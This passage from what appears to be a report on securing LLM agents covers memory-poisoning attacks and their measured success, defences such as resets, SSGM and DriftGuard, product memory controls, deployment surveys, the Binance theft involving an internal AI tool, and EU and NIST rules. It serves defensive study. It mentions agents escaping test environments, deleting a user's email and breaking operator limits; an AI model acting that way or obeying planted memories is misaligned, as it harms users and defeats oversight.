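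Four of the systems almost always stored the attack, so most of the differences arose after storage. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but retrieves short facts about how things are related. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the attacker's instruction. Mem0 has a model extract facts before storing anything, which probably explains why it stored the attack less often.

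These figures are for an untuned attack. When a second model refined the text for each memory system, the attack succeeded in 9% to 46% of later tasks. In sequences that mixed all four areas, with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But it succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora.

Some earlier papers reported higher rates in easier conditions. *MINJA*, an attack that needs only ordinary queries, reportedly got its entries into the agent's memory more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the attack was tested largely under idealised conditions.

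Commercial products are vulnerable too. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product stored the false memory in 24 cases. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so 96% is not the success rate of a typical attack. In their larger test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of false memories about things like the user's preferences, but only 6.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions.

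### Six controls

Researchers and companies have proposed six main ways to limit the damage:

- A reset clears the whole memory, on a schedule or after a warning sign.
- Separate memory for each session, user or project keeps a false entry from spreading to the others.
- Source labels record where an entry came from, so that the framework can give less weight to claims from email than to the user's own statements.
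- Checks before writing reject suspicious entries.
- Expiry dates delete entries after a set time.
- A version history lets someone restore an earlier state.

A scheduled reset limits how long a false entry lasts, even if nobody notices it. If false entries are equally likely to arrive on any day, each lasts N/2 days on average with a reset every N days. If a false entry made an assistant misdirect every invoice it sent, at two invoices a day, it would misdirect about 7 with a weekly reset and 30 with a reset every 30 days. Expiry dates work similarly for single entries, but they also remove facts that are still true.

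*MemPoison* (2026) supports using source labels. It tested ten agents and found that entries written from tool results or by other agents corrupted later answers more often than entries from the user's input. However, the labels have to carry over when a model merges information from different sources. If it combines an email's claim with something the user said, the new entry should be labelled untrusted, which is how FIDES treats combined data.

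Checks before an entry is saved to memory have had mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues added instructions telling assistants not to save memories at the request of outside documents, and optimized their wording automatically. With these instructions, no attack got a memory into Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6, the success rate of attacks that planted false preferences and similar memories fell to 6.2%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 64.6%. A check at this stage also has little evidence to act on when an entry looks harmless. According to Yang and colleagues, *MemPoison* found that filters admitted entries that became harmful only in combination with others or after a later trigger.

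### A full reset compared with removing one entry

Suppose the office assistant has 200 entries in memory when the employee discovers the false address. Since the attacker's email arrived, the assistant has written two more entries that repeat the error: a note about where it sent the last invoice and a summary of how the company handles billing. The other 197 entries are correct, and 40 of them are newer than the email.

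| Action | False entries left | Sound entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 0 | 197 |
| Remove the original false entry | 2 | 0 |
| Restore the version from before the email | 0 | 40 |
| Remove the false entry and everything derived from it | 0 | 0 |

The full reset needs no investigation, but it may remove safeguards as well as facts. If the employee once asked the assistant to confirm before deleting anything, and that request was stored only in memory, the reset erases it.

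Removing only the original entry keeps all the useful information, but the assistant can still find the false address in the other two entries and may write it into new ones. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the attack, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least one later copy of it. With the refined attacks, the range was 37% to 63%.

Restoring an earlier version is a good compromise if the team knows when the email arrived, though it may also undo legitimate corrections, such as a client's new phone number. The last option is the best, but it requires a record of which entries were derived from which others, and few of the products described below document such a record.

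None of these actions deletes the email. If the assistant reads it again, it may save the same false address the next day.

### SSGM and the distance from a trusted record

Lam and colleagues propose a more systematic way to restore memory. In their March 2026 framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), the agent can rewrite its working memory but can only add to a separate log of its raw observations. The system regularly compares the working memory with the log and corrects the working memory.

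They measure memory drift, which is different from the drift in behaviour that monitors look for, as a distance:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current memory and K is the trusted record. In practice, the log is used in place of K. E is a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and sim is the cosine similarity of the lists for M and K. If the similarity is 0.9, the drift is 0.1. In an example from the paper, repeated summarising turns a liking for mildly spicy food into a love of very spicy food, and the drift grows with each summary.

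If each memory update adds at most ε to the drift, T updates can add up to Tε. Correcting the memory every N updates limits the drift to roughly Nε. For 1,000 updates with a correction every 50, the limit is 20 times lower. This assumes that each correction leaves only a small, fixed error, which is hard to achieve.

The measure is better suited to detecting gradual distortion than poisoning. The log contains the attacker's email, so a memory that accurately repeats the email shows little drift. One changed address among 200 entries would also hardly affect a measure of overall meaning.

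SSGM has other checks that might catch the false address. One rejects any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts. If the correct address is in that set, the check blocks the attack, but it also blocks a genuine change of address, a conflict that Lam and colleagues acknowledge. Another filters out entries that the assistant hasn't retrieved for a while, so a false address that it uses every week would never expire.

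Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a set of design principles with hypotheses for others to test, and report no experiment. Checking every memory update would slow the agent down, so they suggest running some of the checks in the background.

### DriftGuard and the entry that caused the problem

A harmful entry has to be identified before it can be removed, and the most suspicious-looking entry may be harmless. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One looks odd but has no effect, while another that looks routine supplies an attacker's payment address. The researchers could identify the cause only by changing one memory at a time and rerunning the booking.

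DriftGuard, published in November 2026, does this in advance to train a smaller model:

1. It stops a recorded task just before an action and has a language model remove any harmful instruction from one retrieved memory, leaving the useful facts.
2. It continues the task twice from the same point, once with the original memory and once with the edited one.
3. It records whether the edit changed the next action, prevented a successful attack, prevented a breach of policy or turned a failed task into a success.
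4. It repeats the comparison three times and takes the majority result for each of the four questions.
5. It trains a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the four results from what the agent knows before it acts.

The trained model makes four predictions for each retrieved memory and uses the highest as the memory's score. If the score reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

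Pan and colleagues tested detection on three benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard found 55% to 73% of harmful memories at a setting that also flagged 10% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples and the same information, found 40% to 56%. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful, so about four in five flagged memories would be false alarms at that setting. That share would be higher in a company where poisoning is rarer.

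The results were better when DriftGuard protected a working agent. Across three attacks and three other benchmarks, it reduced the attack success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%. In the worst case, a sleeper attack, it raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 11.5% to 56.1%.

| Defence | Added time per task | Added tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| DriftGuard | 1.5 seconds | 986 |
| A-MemGuard | 6.2 seconds | 2,603 |
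| A language model that inspects each memory | 8.5 seconds | 3,127 |
| SMSR, which runs the agent repeatedly | 17.2 seconds | 1,842 |

The table leaves out the computation needed to produce the training data, which requires several replays for every memory at every action. Rewriting accounts for about 80% of DriftGuard's added time, so the delay depends on how many memories it flags. Pan and colleagues chose a separate, very low threshold for each benchmark, between 0.03 and 0.09. At thresholds near zero, DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything and task success fell sharply. A team would therefore need its own labelled examples to set the threshold. The main comparison covers only poisoned runs, so it doesn't show how much useful work DriftGuard would disrupt when the memory is clean.

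During training, DriftGuard changes one memory at a time, so it may miss attacks that spread an instruction over several memories. Pan and colleagues also warn that DriftGuard may not be safe against unfamiliar attacks.

### Memory controls in current products

Users can view and delete at least some of what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot remember. The products differ more in how they separate memories and when they delete them:

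| Product | How it separates memory | Temporary mode | Deletion by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | By account, with project-only memory as an option | Temporary chats | None documented for saved memories |
| Claude | By account and by project | Incognito chats | Entries outlast the chats they came from |
| Gemini | By account | Temporary chats | Chat activity after 18 months by default |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | By user | Temporary chats | None for saved memories |
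| Google's Memory Bank | By user or another identity the developer chooses | Up to the developer | Optional |

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat creates no memories, and the user can also stop it from reading existing ones. A temporary chat is therefore a sensible place to open a suspicious document. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that can add to memory. Some ChatGPT plans also include a version history for saved memories.

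Claude has the clearest full reset, a button that permanently deletes all memories, including those of separate projects. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also describes a switch for company administrators that immediately deletes every member's memory. It could serve as an emergency reset, but using it to remove one person's false entry would delete everyone else's memory too.

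Memory Bank has the best tools for repairing one entry. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, it keeps every version of each memory for 365 days by default, and a developer can restore an earlier version or recover a deleted memory within 48 hours. Developers can also label versions with their source. But the restore function works on one memory at a time, so returning all memories to an earlier date would take extra code. If the attack created the entry, there is no clean version to restore, so the developer has to delete it.

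Companies that use the assistants have fewer controls. Microsoft says that administrators can search for and delete employees' Copilot memories, but cannot restrict what Copilot stores or apply their usual retention rules. Changes to Copilot's memory do not appear in the audit log, and Anthropic does not log individual members' memory edits either. A security team may therefore be unable to find out when a false memory was added.

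The documentation for these five products describes no automatic reset for security reasons, only automatic deletion based on age or a changed setting. Google lets Gemini users change the 18-month limit to 3 or 36 months or turn it off. For Memory Bank, Google Cloud's *Memory Bank を設定する*, a Japanese setup guide from 2025, lists no expiry time by default. Google Cloud warns developers about memory poisoning, but instead of resets it recommends filtering inputs with Model Armor, testing for attacks, and running risky actions in a sandbox with human review. Adaptive attackers defeated Model Armor and other filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

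### Why resets are rarely a default

Memory is a selling point. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a team that explains once how it defines its metrics and never has to repeat it. A weekly reset would make the team explain this every week, even if nobody had attacked it. Every user would notice the inconvenience, but only the few whose memory contained something harmful would benefit.

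Resetting memory only after a warning sign would be less disruptive, but often there is no sign. Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents retrieved planted memories in 90% to 98% of cases when the request was on a related topic, but in only 3% to 18% when it was not. A false entry about invoices can therefore go unused until someone sends an invoice. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned agents still completed most ordinary tasks about as well as before, so a team that monitors only task success would probably miss the attack. Users who look for the entry may not find it either. ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, can omit details that the product still uses.

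Deleting a chat or a memory also does not always remove the information for good. In ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, deleting a chat does not delete a separate memory saved from it. Anthropic's older memory system removed information from deleted chats, but the current one leaves the entries in place. Deleted memories can also return if the chats they came from remain. If a ChatGPT user clears the memory and later turns it back on, the product may create new memories from old chats. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something it learned from a connected app to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because either one can bring the information back. A company may also be legally required to keep some of these records.

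A team can depend less on resets by keeping facts such as payment addresses out of the agent's memory. If the addresses are in a company directory that the agent can read but not change, the framework can check each invoice's recipient against the directory before the invoice is sent.

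## How teams that run agents choose their defences

Companies need people to choose these defences, fit them to their agents and keep them working. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the people who do this work. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in production or on trial.

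The researchers found many of the teams through their own professional networks, so the sample probably leans towards well-connected companies. Google, Amazon, IBM, Accenture and other companies funded the work through gifts, and several of these companies sell AI services. Survey questions were optional, and some results are based on only about 30 answers.

### Short runs, rented models and home-made frameworks

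Among the surveyed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 had fixed the general order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but cannot change the sequence.

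Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, generally because those performed best. The others chose open models to save money on heavy workloads or because regulations kept them from sharing data. Fourteen teams did no further training. Several said training takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it when the underlying model changed. Even without training, an agent's prompts and tests depend on how one model behaves, and a newer model can break them. Some teams therefore kept old models running alongside new ones.

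Seventeen of the interviewed teams had also written their own agent framework. They gave three reasons: the framework had to fit their existing systems, the basic loop is easy to write, and some companies' security rules ban certain outside libraries. In the survey, by contrast, 61% used an outside framework such as LangChain, though only 29 people answered that question.

In the interviews, teams put correct and useful output ahead of security, and for security they relied mostly on limiting what the agent could do. One agent that investigates outages writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Others work in a sandbox, and their changes have to pass fixed checks before anyone applies them. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees. Several interviewed teams had deliberately started with internal users because mistakes do less harm inside the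 company and colleagues can catch them.

These limits do not fully protect confidential data, which 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve. Read-only access stops an agent from deleting a client's records, but the agent can still leak them if it has any way to send information out.

### What this means for the published defences

*Measuring Agents in Production* did not ask teams why they had rejected particular defences. The consequences below are inferences from how the teams work.

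Most of the interviewed teams use closed models, so they depend on the model's maker for any defence that changes the model, such as StruQ or Meta-SecAlign. At most, they can fine-tune the model through whatever service the maker offers.

A defence built into one framework also doesn't help teams that wrote their own. A developer who uses Microsoft's Agent Framework can add the company's version of FIDES in a few lines of code, but a team with its own framework would have to rebuild it. More of these teams could use Progent's server, which sits between the agent and its tools. A company that bans outside libraries might also ban an open-source filter such as LlamaFirewall.

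Teams need to test their defences again after each model update, because a new model may resist more injections, write poorer summaries during compaction, or confuse the variables that FIDES uses to hide data. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Those methods would probably reveal that a defence was blocking useful work, but they would provide little evidence about security because few attacks are likely to occur during the trial.

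Running costs and delay may matter less than the papers suggest. Two thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams described the cost of running a model as negligible next to the cost of the experts it helps. Such a team could tolerate CaMeL's extra tokens and delays, so the main obstacle would be the work of adopting it. Voice agents are an exception because they have to keep up with a conversation.

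CaMeL might also do better in these companies than on AgentDyn, where it failed because the agent had to change its plan. An insurance agent that follows a fixed sequence of stages seldom has to do that. But the fixed sequence already provides part of the protection CaMeL offers, because an injected document cannot add a stage. The insurance agent's developers may therefore see less reason to adopt CaMeL.

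The data are about a year old, and agents can now work for hours or days, so the ten-step figure has probably risen. As runs get longer, teams that relied on frequent human checks will lose some of that protection unless they replace it.

### Security teams turn to tools they already have

The developers of an agent often share these decisions with a company's security staff. In September 2026 the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu published the AI Security Decisions Report, based on answers from more than 300 security professionals. According to Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, the respondents secured AI in these ways, from most to least common:

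1. General-purpose security tools and processes that they already had
2. Features that AI and cloud providers build into their products
3. Controls that the organisation built itself
4. Products made specifically for AI security

The first choice is sensible for much of the work. Ordinary access controls, for example, can keep an office assistant out of the payroll system. But general-purpose tools can miss an attack that arrives through an agent, as the monitoring system did in IBM's test of the GitHub assistant.

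The survey also asked which parts of an AI system had a dedicated control. Three parts that make agents work were the least likely to have one: the layer that connects the model to its tools, the data that flows through the agent (including prompts, retrieved documents and memory), and the credentials with which the agent acts. Respondents most often named the data and the credentials when asked what worried them, but many had not yet set up controls specifically for them.

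Organisations reported having AI-generated code more often than any other asset, but almost none named it as their main worry. Fewer than half of those that had it had a dedicated control for it. Zeltser suggests that respondents either trust their existing code checks or have not thought much about the question.

The survey was short and anonymous. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone who works on securing AI to take part and share it, so the respondents probably care more about the subject than most. Zeltser and Yu also maintain the AI Defense Matrix, a framework for planning AI security, and a catalogue of products arranged by it, so they benefit if readers conclude that they need to look for gaps in their defences. The low rank of AI-specific products is more credible because it does little to promote the catalogue.

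Buyers who want a specialised product face a confusing market. Zeltser (2026), in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, compares it to a shop without aisles, where categories overlap and vendors name products after what they hope to offer. A team comparing three "agent firewalls" might find that one filters injections, another applies fixed rules to tool calls, and the third mainly keeps logs.

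### Safeguards that practitioners recommend but rarely use

Even security specialists often don't use the safeguards they recommend. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. The interviewees came from 17 organisations, and all had used LLMs.

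| Safeguard | Support in the interviews | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model relevant company documents to work from | Nearly everyone | One participant |
| Fine-tuning a model for security work | Proposed as a general remedy | Nobody |
| Running models on the company's own servers or in a private cloud | Almost everyone, against data leaks | 19 also used commercial cloud services |
| Having people check the output | Most | Common, but some admitted skipping it |

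The first two safeguards are mainly meant to reduce errors, and the study covers LLMs in security work rather than agents in general, so it cannot show how many teams use an injection filter or a sandbox. It does show that teams can know about a safeguard and want it but still not use it.

Participants said they lacked the data, resources and skills to train a model, and one called the effort "disproportionate". Human review, the most widely used safeguard, needs none of these. Many participants also felt pressure to adopt LLMs quickly because competitors and attackers were doing so. Thurner and colleagues worry that this pressure leads teams to adopt the models before the safeguards are ready.

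### Nobody clearly in charge

If an injected email makes the office assistant send salary data to a stranger, the model's maker, the platform and the company can each reasonably blame the other two. The maker could have trained the model better, the platform could have labelled the email as untrusted, and the company could have restricted the assistant's recipients. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a security chief who asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for an LLM's mistake.

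Often the customer's company has not settled who is responsible either. In the AI Security Decisions Report, the security chief or central security leadership was mainly accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared the job with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet decided. This last group was about twice as likely to report no dedicated AI controls as respondents with an accountable security chief. The group is small, and both problems could have a common cause, such as the company having only just started using AI.

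Other surveys had different results. In a survey commissioned by Google, Cloud Security Alliance (2025) found that security teams led AI protection in 53% of organisations. Proofpoint (2025), which sells security software, found that chief information officers led these decisions, rather than security chiefs. The respondents and questions differed between the surveys, so the figures cannot be combined. The results are not evidence that companies have a settled way of assigning the job.

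Leaders may also believe their organisation has controls that their staff have never seen, which gives them little reason to pay for them. In a survey by the training organisation SANS (2026), half of the leaders thought their organisation had a formal programme for AI risk, but practitioners disagreed. The security vendor Backslash, which distributes the report, has a commercial interest in such findings.

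Companies can divide part of the responsibility by contract. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, advises customers to agree with an AI vendor on when it must report an incident, which records it must hand over, who fixes weaknesses and how the two sides share damages. A small customer that accepts a large vendor's standard terms will have little chance to negotiate any of this.

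### Agents that arrive without a review

Some agents never go through a security review, because an employee can install a coding agent or connect an assistant to a mailbox in minutes, without a purchase that would prompt one. A review might check whether the sandbox is on by default. Without it, the employee gets the vendor's defaults, and the security team that would choose the agent's defences may not know it exists.

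Netskope (2026) reports that 94% of the organisations it surveyed had gaps in their view of AI activity, and that 88% could not tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones. Netskope sells products that monitor and control such activity, so these figures are weak evidence of the scale of the problem. It also reports that 73% of organisations used AI tools, while only 7% had governance that enforces policy in real time. This comparison is even weaker evidence, because the first figure counts any AI tool and the second counts only a demanding form of control. The 66-point difference therefore does not measure how many organisations are unprotected.

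One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that employees had forwarded company data to their private email to put it into ChatGPT. A strict rule can therefore move the risk to a place where the company has no controls. An approved assistant that is easy to use might protect the data better than a ban.

### Scarce skills and savings nobody sees

Several published defences need people who understand both security and the business, for instance to label data for FIDES or review Progent's rules. Few companies have many such people, and the two IBM tests showed what can happen when developers make these judgements without them.

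Surveys describe the same shortage, though their sponsors sell remedies for it. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor* (2025), which announces the survey that Google commissioned, reports that the supply of skilled people lags behind the adoption of AI. Lakera, which sells protection for AI applications, found in its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) that only a fraction of organisations had the safeguards or expertise they needed. Money alone may not solve the problem, since 90% of the organisations in Netskope's survey had raised their AI security budgets, yet 29% felt less secure than a year earlier.

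Incentives are a further barrier. A defence has a visible cost every month, but nobody sees the losses it prevents. Suppose that a defence for the office assistant costs $30,000 a year, including maintenance and lost work. Without it, the company has a 5% chance each year of an incident that costs $1,000,000, and the defence would prevent four out of five such incidents. The expected saving is

0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $40,000 a year

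The defence is therefore worth buying. But a company that doesn't buy it has an 86% chance (0.95³) of going three years without an incident and saving $90,000. A manager who skips the defence will therefore usually look prudent, while one who buys it and has no incident cannot show that it made any difference.

The calculation changes again if other people bear part of the loss. If half of the $1,000,000 falls on clients whose data leaked, the company's own expected saving is only $20,000, which no longer covers the cost of the defence. A company that counts only its own losses would then reject the defence, even though the expected saving for the company and its clients combined exceeds the cost.

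In practice, teams do not know these probabilities. In Lakera's survey, 15% of respondents reported an incident involving generative AI in the past year, and that figure includes biased outputs as well as attacks. The rest either had no incident or did not notice one. Most teams therefore have no loss of their own to cite when they ask for funding.

### The Binance theft

A large loss can make the benefit of controls visible. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using an internal AI tool as one step in the attack. The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation.

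The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first report on the attack:

- In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and keys involved, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
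- In September, fake recruiters persuaded another employee to download a programming exercise, which infected a work computer.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one of them they found permission to deploy containers.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script that began emptying the wallets.

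According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), Binance has not explained which function of the AI tool the attackers abused, so it is unclear whether prompt injection played any part. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer and may have given the tool instructions as that employee. If so, a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content would not have helped, because the instructions would have come from a trusted account.

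Limits on what the tool could reach would have been more useful in that case. If the assistant had been unable to act on other engineers' machines, it could not have given the attackers control of them, whoever was instructing it. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal considers the AI tool the new element in the attack. The other steps relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy software. Stronger controls in those areas could have stopped the theft even after the attackers had taken over the tool.

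### Whether losses change behaviour

Within a month, Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system, its internal AI tools and their access controls, and promised outside reviews and more spending on AI security, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). It also said it would absorb the loss, which gives it a stronger incentive to improve its defences than a company that can pass losses on to its customers.

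In late November Binance's co-chief executive said the company would tighten employees' access to sensitive information. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance had loosened some of these permissions earlier in the year as part of its drive to use more AI. The article does not link the looser permissions to the theft, but they illustrate a common tradeoff, in which wider access makes AI tools more useful immediately and any harm comes later.

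Earlier losses elsewhere in the industry had produced less change. Hackers have stolen more than $22.3 billion in major cryptocurrency attacks since 2021, according to *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers* (2026), yet security practices still vary widely between exchanges. Jonathan Alexander of the security company OpenZeppelin asks why exchanges lack internal limits that would stop an attacker who has taken over one engineer's computer. Alexander thinks this is partly because some cryptocurrency supporters see transaction limits and automatic reviews as a threat to privacy. Alex Pruden, who runs another security company, expects the theft to bring more investment in safeguards for internal AI tools. Both companies sell security services, and it is too early to check Pruden's prediction.

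Some companies learn from incidents at other companies. Several US banks have tightened control of their own agents since experimental OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and one attack compromised the AI company Hugging Face, although no bank was affected. HeadTopics' *U.S. Banks Tighten AI Agent Security Following OpenAI Outages*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the banks are separating agents from core systems, keeping passwords out of their reach, limiting how long they can run, recording what they do, and preparing to shut them down quickly. Apart from the time limit, most of these are controls that a bank's security staff already apply to people and ordinary software, so the banks could extend them to agents without waiting for a new product.

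## What regulators, standards bodies and insurers ask for

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on LLM agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It mentions most of the published defences but is not binding. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, asks organisations to read and implement it.

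### Broad advice from six agencies

The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. One of their examples of excessive permissions is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Many companies would have to change their agents to follow this advice, since most of the agents surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* retrieved confidential data.

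| Kind of defence | What the agencies recommend | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected base instructions | A clear instruction hierarchy | Whether to use training, prompts or code |
| Injection filters | Filters and analysis of meaning on all inputs | Acceptable error rates |
| Information-flow control | Agents should consider how far to trust each data source | Labels and fixed checks |
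| Sandboxes and approvals | Isolation, approved tool lists, human approval for high-impact actions | Which further actions count as high-impact |
| Drift monitoring | Comparing current objectives with an approved baseline | Measures and alarm thresholds |
| Memory resets | Rollback to earlier, known-good behaviour | Whether and when to clear memory |

The advice is most specific where it draws on ordinary computer security. For example, agents should prove their identity cryptographically before every privileged action and should have no write access to their own logs. The advice is much vaguer about language models, and a company could follow the recommendation on filters by installing PromptGuard 2 or by writing a short list of forbidden phrases. The advice on information flow lets the agent judge what to trust, whereas CaMeL and FIDES take that decision away from the model.

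The section on approvals states that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's consent, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. The GitHub assistant that IBM tested would not have met this criterion, because its users gave consent before the agents had chosen any actions.

The agencies accept no liability for losses from following the guide. They also admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A company that adopted every recommendation would still have no agreed way to show that its agent was secure.

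### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act does bind companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the law with its July 2026 changes marked. The duties most relevant to agents apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it professionally:

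- Providers must give the system an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, and make it resistant to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change its behaviour.
- Providers must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely.
- The system must record relevant events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.
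- Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

The article on cybersecurity does not mention prompt injection, but it covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems broad enough to include it. It does not specify whether a filter would be enough or whether the provider would need something like FIDES. The Act is similarly unspecific about oversight. It requires a specific confirmation step, by two people, only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much. An approval prompt that most users click through, as in Anthropic's experiment, would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

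A high-risk system's instructions must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. This less noticed duty could help buyers. Few makers of agents now publish anything like this.

### Which agents the duties reach, and when

Most agents in this report would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services among the fields it covers. The category also includes AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore likely to be high-risk, while a coding agent or an assistant that summarises email normally is not. Even in the listed fields, a provider can avoid the classification by documenting why its system poses no significant risk. According to the law firm Paul,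 Weiss, the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

A company can also bring an agent into the high-risk category by changing its use. If a firm buys the general-purpose office assistant and uses it to sort job applications, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, with the provider's duties, including robustness. The original maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can therefore leave customers with duties they have little technical means of fulfilling, since they can neither retrain the model nor inspect the framework.

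These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to delays in technical standards meant to give providers practical ways to comply. A provider can also meet the cybersecurity duty through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under that law covers the same requirements.

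Makers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have different duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. They must document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft or tampering. These duties could lead to models that resist injections better, but they do not cover which tools a company's agent may use or what the agent may remember.

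The Commission's AI Office also supervises systems built on such models when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system, with some exceptions. ChatGPT Agent would fit that description. National authorities would normally supervise HubSpot's Breeze platform, which uses OpenAI's models.

### NIST's unfinished work and the OWASP list

The US standards institute NIST began a programme in February 2026 for standards on agent security, identity and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Most of the results that would help a team choose defences are still drafts or plans.

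NIST's control overlays, which select and adapt controls from its security catalogue for a particular kind of system, would be the most directly useful guidance. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one for single agents and another for groups of agents. (Under an executive order of September 2026, US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST published the concept in August 2025, but on 20 October 2026 it still described both agent overlays as proposed. Only the predictive AI overlay had even an outline on the page.

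NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, and it is open for comment until 18 December. The draft should help companies and auditors use the same terms, but it does not require anyone to adopt a control. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposal to give each agent its own identity instead of a shared password. The concept paper consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's permissions should change in real time.

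In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published final guidance on agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. They include limiting network access to a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, sending the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should plant decoys to detect agents that have gone beyond their limits, and check that logs and shutdown controls work before restarting an agent.

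The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without instruction from the operator or an attacker. OpenClaw's deletion of Summer Yue's email could count, if the damage were significant enough. An injected email that made an assistant leak salary data would not, because an attacker gave the instruction, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victim organisations exposed. One of the ten practices is for developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it doesn't give those parties a plan of their own.

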